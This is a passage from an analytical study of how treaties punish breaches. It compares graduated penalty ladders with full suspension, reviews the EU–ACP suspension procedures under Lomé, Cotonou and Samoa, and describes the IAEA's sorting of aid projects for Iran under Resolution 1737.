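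Both schools claimed the same success over oil pollution. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains widely ignored them. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes stressed that an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Because breaches became easier to see and more expensive at the same time, it is unclear which change mattered more. The case does suggest that drafters should choose triggers that inspectors can check, because a supplier's threat to cut benefits is credible only if it can prove the breach.

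### Matching the penalty to the gain

Downs and colleagues used a simple model to show how penalties must grow as commitments grow. Without a treaty, two states would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent. A treaty lowers both tariffs equally and benefits both states, but each would do better by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods. The model discounts future losses at about 5 per cent per period.

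In this model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Deeper treaties need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of cooperating. Even an endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs the modellers chose, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact numbers. The model also measures severity by how long the punishment lasts, and it assumes the injured state reliably knows who cheated. If the accusation could be wrong, an endless punishment would be disastrous.

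Downs and colleagues judge a penalty only by whether the offender loses at least as much as it could gain from the breach. The penalty need not resemble the breach or equal the harm to the other side. The law of countermeasures instead requires a response proportionate to the injury. If the offender gains a great deal from a breach that injures the complaining state only slightly, a lawful countermeasure may be too small to deter it. Parties can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on graduated cuts, each set according to the likely gain.

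Governments often prefer not to punish a breach severely. Downs and colleagues suggested that political leaders expect to face domestic pressure to break the rules one day, so they choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow an occasional breach. Every party may therefore have wanted the first response to be mild.

### A ladder and immediate full suspension compared

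Suppose a state gains 10 units a month by cheating. Under a ladder of rising cuts, the supplier cuts nothing in the first month of the breach, then cuts benefits worth 5, 20 and 40 units in the next three months. Under immediate full suspension, it cuts 40 units every month. In both cases, the supplier notices the breach at once and restores the benefits as soon as the breach stops. A state that the supplier wrongly accuses suffers the same cuts but gains nothing.

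| Month | Cut under the ladder | Cheat's running total, ladder | Cheat's running total, full suspension | Innocent state's total loss, ladder | Innocent state's total loss, full suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −30 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | −60 | 5 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | −90 | 25 | 120 |
| 4 | 40 | −25 | −120 | 65 | 160 |

A state that cheats for all four months under the ladder ends up 25 units worse off. But if it stops after the second month, it keeps a gain of 15 units, so a well-informed cheat will stop then. Under full suspension, a state never makes a net gain by cheating.

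The comparison reverses when the supplier penalizes a state by mistake. If the supplier clears an innocent state after two months, that state loses 5 under the ladder and 80 under full suspension. A state that broke the rules through incapacity, gained nothing and needed two months to fix the breach would lose the same amounts.

The difference of 75 equals what five cheats would keep by exploiting the ladder. If a cheat's gain is a fair measure of the harm it does, the ladder is the better choice when the supplier wrongly accuses more than one innocent state for every five that cheat and stop in time. If cheating harms others far more than it benefits the cheat, as a secret weapons programme might, full suspension can be the better choice even with many more wrongful accusations. Much of the dispute between the two schools is therefore about how often accusations are wrong or breaches unintended,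 and how much damage an unpunished breach does.

Three repairs can make the ladder harder to exploit.

A supplier can start with a larger cut for more serious breaches. The opening cut must at least equal the cheat's monthly gain, which is 10 here. If the supplier starts with the cut of 5, the cheat could stop after a month and keep 5, whereas the cut of 20 would leave it down 10. However, if the supplier starts at 20, a mistake that takes two months to clear up causes a loss of 60 instead of 5, so drafters would want strong evidence before allowing it.

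The supplier can also keep a record of past breaches and punish repeat breaches more heavily. Without a record, a state could cheat for two months, comply for one and begin again, which would earn it 60 a year. If a second breach starts at the cut of 20, the state loses 10 in the first month of that breach, and its total from both breaches falls from 15 to 5. Ostrom's villagers used the same method when they raised penalties for repeat offenders. It stops a state from profiting more than once, but the state still profits from its first round of cheating. The supplier should also remove accusations that prove false from the record, or an innocent state will face a larger cut at the start of its next dispute.

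The supplier could take away that remaining profit of 15 by continuing the cut of 5 for three more months after the cheating stops in the second month. A state cleared by then would lose nothing more, so this remedy is gentler on the innocent than a larger first cut. The supplier must recover more if some breaches go undetected. Two months of cheating earn 20, so if the supplier catches only half of such breaches, cheating breaks even on average only if the state loses 40 in total each time it is caught. The ladder has already cut 5, so the supplier would have to recover another 35.

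Recovering the gain also matters when it arrives all at once. Suppose a cheating state copies a valuable design in the first month, gains 50 and then complies. If the supplier suspends all benefits for only that month, the state still profits by 10, so the supplier would have to continue the cut for a second month. But this works only if the state still wants the benefits. North Korea's exit in 1994 left the Agency with nothing to withhold.

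### Villagers, companies and states

Later work on responsive regulation is more cautious about whether officials can follow the steps. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, noted that gradual escalation had proved hard to carry out, even though academics and regulators paid more attention to the pyramid than to the rest of the theory. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that success depends on the regulator's lasting ability to align the law and people's moral views. It draws on theories of motivation and close observation of how people comply, not on an experiment that compares penalties. Braithwaite's web page on *responsive regulation* cites a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence and a study of company disclosure rules as evidence that the approach is effective. Even if he is right, states, unlike companies, usually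 do not face a regulator with legal authority over them.

States do resemble villagers and companies in some ways. They deal with each other repeatedly, care about their reputations and are divided internally. In Braithwaite's research on nursing homes and mines, managers sometimes pointed inspectors to a safety problem because they wanted head office to pay for the repair. Chayes and Chayes likewise described governments as collections of ministries, some of which support a treaty while others oppose it. A mild first response to a breach may give the treaty's supporters time to win the argument at home, while a harsh one could make them look naive.

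The differences in information are larger. On many irrigation canals, monitoring takes almost no effort, because the next farmer in the rotation is waiting for the water. Ostrom's villagers also knew a great deal about each other's circumstances, so they could tell a desperate neighbour from a greedy one. A supplier state usually depends on inspectors whom the recipient can obstruct, and it may have its own political reasons to assume the worst. Mistaken findings are therefore more likely, which favours a mild first response. But real cheats can also go unnoticed for longer, which favours recovering more from them afterwards.

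Leaving is usually easier for a state than for a farmer, whose fields cannot move to another canal. A state can renounce a treaty or find another supplier. The harshest sanctions can also be more dangerous when used against a state. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) qualifies the claim that the threat of severe sanctions steers disputes back to persuasion, because violence as the final sanction can be counterproductive.

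Downs and colleagues also raised the possibility of admitting only states that will rarely need to break the rules. A smaller group could set stricter commitments and enforce them, although it would lose whatever the excluded states might have contributed. The researchers did not know whether states have to choose between strict commitments and wide membership.

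## 1995 to 2026: consultation before suspension in the Lomé, Cotonou and Samoa agreements

The European Union's agreements with African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states were meant to combine wide membership with commitments that became stricter over time. Under the Lomé Convention, first signed in 1975, Europe gave aid and trade preferences to ACP states, which eventually numbered about seventy. The Cotonou Agreement replaced it in 2000, and the Samoa Agreement has applied provisionally since January 2024. From 1995, either side could suspend benefits under these agreements if the other violated human rights or democratic principles, but it had to consult the other side first except in urgent cases.

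### Article 366a of the Lomé Convention

Europe was cutting aid over human rights long before it had a treaty clause that allowed this. According to The Irish Times' *Abuses lead to penalties in the form of aid freeze*, Europe imposed sanctions on Uganda between 1976 and 1979 and suspended Lomé aid to about a dozen countries between 1990 and 1996, including Togo, Equatorial Guinea, Sudan and Nigeria. The earlier cuts had no clearer basis in the treaty than the Dutch suspension of aid to Suriname in 1982.

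The parties filled this gap when they revised the convention in 1995. Article 5 treated human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law as "essential elements", and the new Article 366a set out what either side could do if the other failed to respect them. *Nonexecution Clause in the Relationship between the European Union*, a legal analysis, describes the article as a system of guarantee. The word "essential" echoed the Vienna Convention's test for a material breach. Before the revision, an accused government could have argued that abuses were not a material breach because the purpose of an aid treaty was development, but it could hardly argue this after agreeing that human rights were an essential element.

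A party that suspected a breach had to invite the other to consultations, which had to begin within 15 days and would normally last no more than 30. The ACP side was represented, alongside the accused state, by the three ACP states that were the previous, current and next holders of the group's presidency, and the accused state could choose two more ACP ministers. If the talks failed, or the state refused them, the complaining party could take "appropriate steps", up to full suspension as a last resort. It had to give notice before taking any measure and revoke it once the reasons for it had disappeared. Neither the IAEA Statute nor the Vienna Convention contains such a duty to restore benefits.

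Far more money was at stake than in the IAEA's programme for North Korea. The revised convention made 14,625 million ECU (the European currency unit, the euro's predecessor) available over five years from March 1995. Divided equally among seventy states, that would be about 42 million ECU a year each, although the total included loans and regional funds.

The 1995 revision also let Europe slow payments without alleging a breach. A state's aid programme normally committed only 70 per cent of its expected allocation, and more could follow after a review, within three years, of what the state had achieved. Another new provision resembled an exempt benefit. If a state could not sign or carry out its aid programme, the state itself, or other ACP states on its behalf, could ask for its unused money to go to its population as emergency relief.

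### Cotonou's Article 96, step by step

The Cotonou Agreement kept this design. A 2005 amendment, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Article 96*, added a requirement that both sides "exhaust all possible options for dialogue" under Article 8 before formal consultations begin. Article 8 provides for regular political dialogue on any subject of common interest, so the parties should already be talking when a problem appears.

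If the dialogue does not resolve the problem, the complaining party sends its information to the other party and the joint ACP-EU Council of Ministers, and invites the other party to consultations. The talks focus on what the accused state has done or will do to put matters right. They must begin within 30 days of the invitation and can then last up to 120 days, with the parties agreeing on the length according to the nature and gravity of the violation. Aid continues in the meantime, because measures are allowed only if the talks produce no acceptable solution or the accused state refuses to attend.

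Article 96 then allows the complaining party to take appropriate measures, which must comply with international law and be proportional to the violation. The party must give priority to measures that "least disrupt" the agreement, and suspension is a last resort. Under the law of countermeasures, by contrast, a response must be proportional to the injury to the complaining state. Article 96's test suits commitments on democracy, because a rigged election in Togo does not injure Belgium in any ordinary sense.

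The urgency exception covers "exceptional cases of particularly serious and flagrant violation" that need an immediate reaction. A party that relies on it may act before talks but must immediately notify the other side and the joint Council. The accused state can then ask for consultations on the usual timetable. The exception is better defined than "special urgency" in the Vienna Convention because it requires both a grave breach and a need for speed. However, the party that wants to act still decides whether a case qualifies.

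Article 96 requires all measures to end "as soon as the reasons for taking them no longer prevail", but does not specify who decides this. In practice the EU opened the procedure, chose the measures and decided when to lift them. The clause was formally reciprocal, but the European Commission's list of procedures up to 2015 contains only ACP states. These states gave Europe no aid that they could have withheld in return.

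Under Annex VII, reproduced in the *Cotonou Agreement* (2000), the political dialogue before consultations should be systematic and formal, and the parties may jointly set benchmarks with intermediate objectives and deadlines. Such benchmarks could later serve as criteria for restoring benefits, but the annex does not require them. The complaining party may skip this dialogue if the other side persistently breaks earlier commitments or does not negotiate in good faith. The 30 days before consultations give ACP and European governments time to confer among themselves. Article 8 dialogue continues after measures begin, to help the affected state "normalise the relationship".

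By 2016, governments had tried the intensified dialogue in only two cases, both very recent, according to the *Evaluation of the Cotonou Partnership Agreement* (2016). The European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief issued the evaluation jointly.

Article 97 of Cotonou provides for consultations and appropriate measures in serious cases of corruption. Corruption comes under good governance, which the agreement calls a "fundamental" element rather than an essential one. Corruption was also one of the reasons for the Article 96 procedure against Liberia.

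Article 96 sets the order of talks and measures but leaves the measures to be decided case by case. It does not tie specific cuts to specific breaches or list any benefits as exempt.

### Seventeen procedures

The European Commission's evaluation lists 17 procedures between 2000 and 2015, with their causes, measures and dates. Burundi's procedure was still open when the evaluation appeared, and the EU lifted the measures in February 2022. The table below shows the number of months from the start of each procedure to the end of the measures. Budget support is money paid directly into a government's treasury.

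| Country and start | Cause | Main measures | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, September 2000 | Election irregularities | Aid partly suspended and redirected to civil society and the private sector | 63 |
| Fiji, October 2000 | Coup | New programmes conditional on elections and a legitimate government | 6 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, February 2001 | Election irregularities | Limited conditions | 16 |
| Liberia, July 2001 | Links to abuses by rebels, press restrictions, corruption | Aid instalments conditional on elections | 7 |
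| Zimbabwe, January 2002 | Election irregularities, decline in human rights and the rule of law | Budget support suspended, aid redirected to civil society, targeted sanctions | 127 |
| Central African Republic, May 2003 | Coup | Macroeconomic support suspended | 25 |
| Guinea-Bissau, January 2004 | Coup | No suspension, special funds for the transition | 8 |
| Togo, April 2004 | Election irregularities | No suspension | 43 |
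| Guinea, July 2004 | Election irregularities | Part of upcoming aid suspended | 57 |
| Mauritania, November 2005 | Coup | Next aid programme conditional on elections | 6 |
| Fiji, April 2007 | Coup | Next aid programme and sugar allocation conditional on commitments | 77 |
| Mauritania, October 2008 | Coup | Current support partly suspended, later budget support conditional | 6 |
| Guinea, April 2009 | Coup | Debt relief and new aid programme conditional on a change of regime | 55 |
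| Madagascar, July 2009 | Coup | Budget support suspended, EU took over aid management | 41 |
| Niger, December 2009 | Referendum on a third presidential term | Aid partly suspended, EU took over aid management | 9 |
| Guinea-Bissau, March 2011 | Decline in human rights and the rule of law | Budget support and some projects suspended | 51 |
| Burundi, October 2015 | Disputed election and third term | Direct support to the government suspended | 75 |

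The procedures lasted from 168 days, in Mauritania's second case, to more than ten and a half years, in Zimbabwe. The median was 41 months, which is long for measures that should end as soon as the reasons for them no longer apply.

The shortest durations may be too short, because some recorded end dates may mark only the end of the talks. Three durations are between 168 and 180 days, barely longer than the invitation period and talks alone may take. Fiji's first procedure ends in April 2001 in the European Commission's list, but the accompanying discussion dates the case from 2001 to 2003. Moving its end to December 2003 would leave the median at 41 months, but the median would rise if several of the other short cases also lasted longer than recorded.

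The eight procedures that followed coups lasted a median of about 17 months, against 51 months for the other nine. With so few cases the gap could be due to chance, but it has a plausible explanation. After a coup, the EU could ask for an election and a handover to the winner, which outsiders can observe. An incumbent accused of rigging an election would have to risk losing power to comply, and no amount of aid is likely to make up for that. The procedure over Niger's third-term dispute lasted only nine months, but soldiers overthrew the president during that time.

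None of the entries records suspension of the whole agreement. Nine involved stopping some aid, six placed conditions on aid without suspending it, and the other two report no suspension at all. So the EU followed the instruction to prefer less disruptive measures, at least in form. Some conditions cost the recipient nothing at first. In 2006 Mauritania's military rulers risked losing support under the tenth European Development Fund, the main source of EU aid to ACP states, but that fund did not start until 2008. They had time to hold elections before losing any of the money.

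In Madagascar and Niger, the EU took over the duties of the national official who normally authorises spending from the fund, so projects could continue without the government controlling them. In Haiti and Zimbabwe, the EU redirected aid to groups outside the government. Such measures protect some people from the consequences of their rulers' conduct. They can also weaken the pressure on rulers who care more about public services continuing than about who pays for them.

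### Guinea-Bissau, Zimbabwe and Burundi

Guinea-Bissau's army removed the president in September 2003. When consultations opened in January 2004, the EU did not suspend aid. It used the talks to agree on a timetable and found special funds to help pay for the transition, much as the management school would recommend for a government that lacks the means to comply. The procedure ended after eight months. Neighbouring countries, the UN Security Council and the ACP group were all involved, which the European Commission believes made the consultations more effective.

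This quick recovery did not last. In March 2011 the EU opened a second procedure over the decline of human rights and the rule of law. This time it suspended budget support and some projects, and took more than four years to lift the measures. The repeated breach may have justified the larger penalty, as it would in Ostrom's villages. But the length of the second case is poor evidence that the larger penalty made it last longer, because the problems were also deeper.

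The EU began the procedure with Zimbabwe in January 2002, after violence and restrictions on the opposition before a presidential election. It suspended budget support, sent aid through civil society and imposed targeted sanctions, such as travel bans, on members of the ruling group. The measures remained in place until August 2012. Robert Mugabe was president throughout, although he shared power with the opposition from 2009. His government blamed sanctions for the country's economic troubles, which gave it an explanation to offer voters and a complaint to raise with neighbouring states.

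After ten years, neither side could easily claim that aid was about to change Zimbabwe's politics. The government had learned to manage without direct European support, and each year without it weakened the EU's leverage. The EU could not restore support without appearing to accept the conduct that had led to the cut. A suspension ladder with no dates for reviewing a cut can leave both sides in this position.

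In Burundi, President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to seek a third term in 2015 led to protests, a failed coup and a violent crackdown. Consultations opened that October. In March 2016 the EU suspended direct financial support to the government but continued humanitarian aid and projects that directly benefited the population.

Nkurunziza did not stand in the May 2020 election. He died in office that June, and the winner, Évariste Ndayishimiye, was sworn in ten days later. Nkurunziza's third term, which had prompted the procedure, was over, but concerns about repression remained. Burundi and the EU resumed political dialogue, and the new government drew up a roadmap of reforms in human rights, governance and the rule of law. When the EU lifted its measures in February 2022, it cited progress since the 2020 elections and the commitments in the roadmap.

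Burundian exiles had opposed the lifting because, in their view, abuses continued and the government had not earned it. The EU could reply that it had rewarded some real progress and would have more influence over the rest by working with the government. The disagreement was about whether a state should recover benefits when it commits to reforms or only after it has carried them out. Article 96 does not settle this, because the "reasons" for a measure can be as narrow as an illegal third term or as broad as a government's whole record on human rights. As a middle course, the EU could have restored part of its support in return for the roadmap and the rest as each reform took effect.

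### Five successes in seven cases

The European Commission reports that, up to 2007, the measures achieved a positive result, meaning that they promoted a return to democratic rule, in "five out of seven selected cases": the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Fiji, Haiti and Togo. They failed in Zimbabwe and Guinea. This success rate would be impressive for any form of international pressure.

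The evaluation takes the figure from an earlier study and does not explain how that study selected its cases. Ten procedures began between 2000 and 2006, so the seven countries leave out Liberia, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania. Adding them would lower the rate to 50 per cent if all three counted as failures, or raise it to 80 per cent if all three counted as successes. Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania would probably have raised the rate at the time, so the selection did not necessarily favour the EU.

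The dates are a bigger problem, since a researcher who looks for a period of improvement within a long dispute will usually find one. Togo's success covers two periods, 1993 to 1994 and 1998 to 2006, so part of it predates Cotonou. Haiti's success is dated 2001, but the EU kept its measures until the end of 2005.

Several successes were also temporary, and a return to elections that lasts only a few months is a smaller achievement than the word "success" suggests. Civil war broke out in Côte d'Ivoire in September 2002, less than three months after the measures ended. Fiji had another coup in December 2006, and the EU opened a second procedure the following April. Altogether, four of the 13 countries in the list needed two procedures. An aid cut can hardly be expected to stop further coups, and the European Commission accepts that Article 96 cannot provide lasting solutions to deep instability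 in weak states.

Other pressures were strong in most of these cases. The European Commission attributes the good outcomes to the recipient's willingness to engage, a united international response and the involvement of neighbours, regional organisations and the ACP group. The Organization of American States, for example, was heavily involved in Haiti. These conditions might have brought change without any European measures, or they might have made the measures work. A list of successes cannot show which explanation is right.

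Many military rulers hold elections within a few years anyway, because they want recognition or cannot agree on who should rule. Without knowing how often that happens when the EU does nothing, nobody can say how much of the 71 per cent is due to Article 96. A researcher could take all coups and disputed elections in ACP states and compare those that led to Article 96 consultations with those that did not, allowing for differences in aid dependence, regional pressure and the strength of the incumbent.

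Even that comparison would need care, because the EU chose where to act. Critics say the EU used Article 96 only when it thought it could produce a good outcome. If so, the countries it left alone were probably harder cases, and the procedure would look effective even if it had no effect.

Studies of individual cases have a similar limitation, since they can show how a good consultation works but not how often consultations succeed. ECDPM, a Dutch think tank on European development policy, opened a series on Article 96 with Lydie Mbangu's 2005 paper on the Central African Republic, Togo and Guinea-Bissau. It commended the paper because the chosen cases showed how consultations could lead to positive outcomes. The paper, which appeared two years before Togo's measures ended, also stresses the help that the ACP group and the African Union can give.

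### Selective use and growing demands

In 2007 Laakso, Kivimäki and Seppänen completed a joint evaluation of how coherently the EU and its member states had used Article 96. They found that aid cuts had followed every consultation, that the EU used the procedure selectively, and that its demands tended to grow beyond the breach that had prompted the consultation.

If cuts always follow consultations, the invitation serves as notice of a penalty, and the government has little reason to make concessions during the talks. A procedure in which cuts depend on the outcome gives it something to gain. The finding that cuts always follow fits poorly with two cases, Togo and Guinea-Bissau in 2004, for which the European Commission's later list records no suspension. Europe had already suspended aid to Togo in the 1990s, which may explain that case because there was less left to cut. Guinea-Bissau is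 harder to reconcile with the finding, unless the evaluators counted delays or conditions as cuts.

Critics who say the EU used consultations selectively point to what triggered them. Coups were the most common trigger, followed by irregular elections, and the EU never opened consultations over human rights violations alone. A coup is hard to deny and happens on a known date, whereas torture or the harassment of journalists may continue for years without an obvious moment to act. The pattern could therefore reflect ease of proof as well as political preference. Even so, a government that avoided coups and irregular elections could violate one of the essential elements for a long time with little risk.

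In 2004 the European Commission proposed reopening consultations with Côte d'Ivoire over human rights breaches in the civil war. The member states rejected the proposal in the Council, arguing that the threat of civil war would make consultations ineffective. In other cases the EU preferred "silent diplomacy" to consultations, which would attract public attention. Both reasons can be sound, but outsiders cannot easily tell them from reluctance to offend a useful partner.

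The European Commission concedes that political ties influenced decisions about using Article 96. Member states with strong links to a country sometimes argued against using it and sometimes for it, as with Zimbabwe and Burundi, partly because of pressure at home. Researchers also found it unclear whether the measures bound the member states' own aid programmes. If they did not, a government could lose EU money while a former colonial power continued to pay. During the crisis in Côte d'Ivoire from 2002 to 2005, by contrast, the member states stopped their cooperation while the EU remained, which allowed it to lead the coordination of aid when they returned.

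The Central African Republic is the clearest example of how demands grew. The breach was a coup in 2003, but the resumption of macroeconomic support depended on clearer public finances as well as an electoral plan. A strict reader of Article 96 would object that muddled accounts were not the reason for the measure, so they could not be a reason to continue it. The EU can answer that money paid directly into a treasury needs reliable accounts in any case, and that an election held by a bankrupt state may soon lead to another coup. The European Commission has itself criticised Article 96 for dealing with the immediate crisis and neglecting the causes.

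A donor can address those causes without adding demands if it separates the two kinds of condition. It can restore suspended aid when the original breach ends, and apply its ordinary financial standards to new money as it would for any other recipient. Otherwise a state that does what the donor first asked may be no closer to recovering the aid, and will be less inclined to comply next time.

Some ACP governments regarded European demands on human rights as inconsistent with their values and culture, and resisted discussing subjects such as the death penalty, gay rights and the International Criminal Court. The European Commission also reports that many governments showed little commitment to the political dialogue, so the EU led it. In its internal reviews, the Commission still valued the dialogue as an open channel, and a study for the European Parliament described it as a "lifeline" for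 human rights groups in repressive countries. Such groups can benefit from the talks even if the government's behaviour does not change.

The EU also tried rewards, with no better results. It set aside €2.7 billion from the tenth European Development Fund for governments that promised to improve their governance, but the expected changes did not happen and the scheme soon lost its influence. This suggests that Article 96's reliance on penalties does not fully explain its weak results. Many governments preferred losing aid, or forgoing extra aid, to carrying out the reforms.

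Even so, the EU used Cotonou's clause far more than the similar clauses in its agreements with other regions. It has rarely invoked those, preferring targeted sanctions or a review of its aid plans. The EU's later trade agreements with ACP states also refer to Cotonou's appropriate measures, so a state in breach could in principle lose its trade preferences too. The European Commission considered a legal procedure for discussing sensitive subjects useful in itself, but admitted that the parties often just agreed to disagree.

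### Article 101 of the Samoa Agreement

Negotiators for the EU and the Organisation of African, Caribbean and Pacific States (OACPS), formerly the ACP group, initialled a successor to the Cotonou agreement in April 2021, and the parties signed it in Samoa on 15 November 2023. Article 101 of the initialled text, the EU and OACPS's *Partnership Agreement* (2021), replaces Cotonou's procedure with separate timetables for ordinary and serious breaches.

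A party that complains of a breach of any obligation notifies the other party and supplies its evidence. The two then seek a solution "within 90 days of the date of notification". If that is not enough, they hold "structured and systematic consultations". If these produce no solution "within 120 days from the commencement of consultations", the complaining party may take measures proportionate to the breach.

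The periods are shorter for a breach of an essential element or a serious case of corruption. The parties have 60 days from notification to find a solution, and a party may take measures if they fail to agree within 90 days of the start of consultations. The essential elements include obligations on weapons of mass destruction as well as human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In a case of special urgency, defined in nearly the same words as before, a party may act immediately.

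| Agreement and type of breach | Before consultations | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Lomé, essential elements | Up to 15 days after invitation | Normally up to 30 days |
| Cotonou, essential elements | Up to 30 days after invitation, following open-ended dialogue | Up to 120 days |
| Samoa, essential elements and corruption | 60 days after notification | 90 days |
| Samoa, any other obligation | 90 days after notification | 120 days |

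The stated periods for a breach of an essential element add up to 150 days under both Cotonou and Samoa, but Cotonou's 120 days were a maximum, and the EU could act sooner if the talks had clearly failed. Under Samoa, the EU may act only after the 90 days have passed without agreement, unless the case is urgent. The Samoa rule gives the accused state more protection from talks held only as a formality.

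It also leaves room for delay. Cotonou required consultations to begin within 30 days and allowed measures if the accused state refused to consult. Article 101 sets no deadline for starting consultations and does not expressly provide for refusal. Because the 90 days start only when the talks do, a government that keeps proposing new dates for the first meeting could argue that the period has not started. The EU would probably answer that good faith requires the talks to begin within a reasonable time, but that is the same vague standard that caused trouble under the IAEA Statute.

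A new special joint committee, with equal numbers from each side, may advise on how the accused state can comply. It takes part only if the parties concerned agree, and it does not decide whether a breach has occurred. The parties may also invite regional and international bodies into the consultations, which reflects the experience of Haiti and Guinea-Bissau.

The initialled Article 101 omits two of Cotonou's safeguards: the statement that suspension is a last resort, and the duty to revoke measures once the reasons for them have gone. It keeps the provisions that measures must be proportionate and should disturb the agreement as little as possible. In place of the duty to revoke, either party may ask for consultations to find "solutions allowing the withdrawal of appropriate measures". A suspended state therefore has a clear right to request talks on restoration, but no longer has a claim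 to restoration itself. Governments could at least cite the old duty, though it may have had little practical effect, given how long some Cotonou measures lasted.

Under Article 100, termination takes effect six months after written notice, which is longer than North Korea took to leave the IAEA. If consultations began promptly, the EU could take measures 150 days after a complaint, when a state that had given notice on the day it received the complaint would normally still be a party. The notice period would also give the EU time to persuade the state to stay and the state time to reconsider.

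The agreement relies on ordinary dialogue to keep most disputes from reaching these deadlines. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Decision of the OACPS-EU Council of Ministers* (2025) contains joint guidelines for that dialogue, which draw on experience under Cotonou's Article 8. Under the guidelines, the parties should in principle hold national meetings once a year, with jointly agreed agendas and background information shared in advance. At each meeting they should agree on follow-up actions and check them at later meetings. If they disagree, they should meet as often as necessary to avoid Article 101 consultations.

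The guidelines date from September 2025, and the two sides were slow to adopt them. PINA's *120th OACPS Council of Ministers concludes in Brussels* (2025) reports that OACPS ministers were still calling that December for the guidelines to be completed and for an early meeting of the joint Council, which had to approve them. The joint Council also had no rules of procedure nearly two years after provisional application began.

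Dialogue with individual states started without the guidelines. *EU and Papua New Guinea*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the first meeting with that country under the Samoa Agreement. Papua New Guinea presented its progress on good governance and human rights, and the two sides also discussed development programmes, climate change, fisheries and trade. Neither the EU nor any OACPS state appears to have publicly invoked Article 101.

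## 2006 to 2026: Iran, from project-by-project cuts to the return of all UN sanctions

Under Cotonou the EU chose its own measures, but when Iran lost part of its nuclear aid in 2007, the UN Security Council made the decision and the IAEA had to work out what it meant for each project. The Council later lifted its sanctions on Iran under a 2015 nuclear deal, on much blunter terms that could bring all of them back within 30 days. Three European governments used those terms in 2025.

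The dispute was mainly about enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. Power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear work from inspectors for two decades. The Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. Iran continued to enrich uranium, saying its programme was peaceful.

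### What Resolution 1737 spared

On 23 December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Its *Resolution 1737* (2006) also limited the Agency's technical cooperation with Iran to "food, agricultural, medical, safety or other humanitarian purposes". A further exception covered work on certain equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and low-enriched fuel. The Council ordered Iran to stop building a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type that can run on natural uranium and produces plutonium better suited to weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran*, the Agency's Board had already declined in November to help with that reactor.

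These exemptions went well beyond the medical aid that the Board had spared in North Korea in 1994. They also covered the power station at Bushehr, for which Russia had a billion-dollar contract, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007). Russia had a veto, so the Council was unlikely to pass a resolution that stopped the project.

The resolution did not provide for consultation before the cut. Four days after the vote, Mohamed ElBaradei, the Agency's Director General, told the chairman of the Board that his staff would continue only the aid that appeared to be allowed. By early February they had suspended three fellowships, one place on a training course, fifteen purchases and shipments, and every project they thought the resolution ruled out. The Board did not approve the cuts until 8 March. An interim hold like this prevents a state from collecting benefits while a committee deliberates,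 and is easy to reverse if the committee rejects the cut.

### Sorting 55 projects

The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) lists the 55 projects open to Iran and explains the treatment of each. Most were regional or interregional, shared with other countries, so the Agency could exclude Iran from an activity without stopping it for everyone else.

| Type of project | Could proceed | Only activity by activity, after screening | Could not proceed | Total |
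|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 11 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Regional | 20 | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| Interregional | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 33 | 12 | 10 | 55 |

The Secretariat, the Agency's staff, first had to interpret the Council's wording. It took "safety" to cover anything that might directly protect people or the environment from radiation, including the safety of nuclear plants, and "other humanitarian purposes" to mean activities directly related to basic human needs and welfare.

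Some projects were easy to classify. The Secretariat let one that helped Iran prepare radioactive medicines for treating cancer proceed as "entirely for medical purpose". Having the word "safe" in its title or aims was not enough for a project to continue. The Secretariat stopped one that trained the owners of future nuclear power stations to run them safely and reliably, because it was essentially about expanding nuclear power, but allowed similar training for Bushehr as a safety project.

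The test was harder to apply where one technology had several uses. The Secretariat stopped a project on toughening the plastic coating of cables with radiation, because its purpose was industrial. It allowed a study of treating sewage with radiation, because cleaner water would reduce disease. A regional project on radiation and plastics could lead to healthcare products or to composite materials with military uses, so Iran could take part only in activities that the Secretariat had screened. Even two projects wholly about reactor safety needed screening, to exclude help with heavy-water plants.

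The Tehran Research Reactor was perhaps the hardest case. Iran wanted a safety evaluation to find out whether it could upgrade the reactor. The Secretariat approved the project on the grounds of safety and the exception for light-water reactors. But an evaluation that makes an upgrade possible may also make the reactor more useful, and judging a project by its purpose offers no obvious way to separate safety from usefulness. In 2010 Iran said it was enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent to fuel this same reactor, which produces medical isotopes. That enrichment brought Iran much closer to weapons material.

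Of the ten projects refused completely, five were mainly about management and strategy, three concerned future nuclear power, one would have helped to organise a new nuclear technology centre and one was the cable project. The Secretariat refused them because they fell outside the list of permitted purposes, not on the ground that any would help Iran to enrich uranium. Iran's ambassador to the Agency told reporters that none of the affected projects had anything to do with enrichment, and the annex largely supports his claim.

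Officials counted the cuts in different ways. In the United Nations' *Chair of Committee Monitoring Iran Sanctions Briefs Security Council* (2007), the Belgian ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee reported that the Agency would suspend 22 projects. He had added the 12 screened projects to the ten that the Agency stopped outright, although some work under those 12 could continue under the Secretariat's classification.

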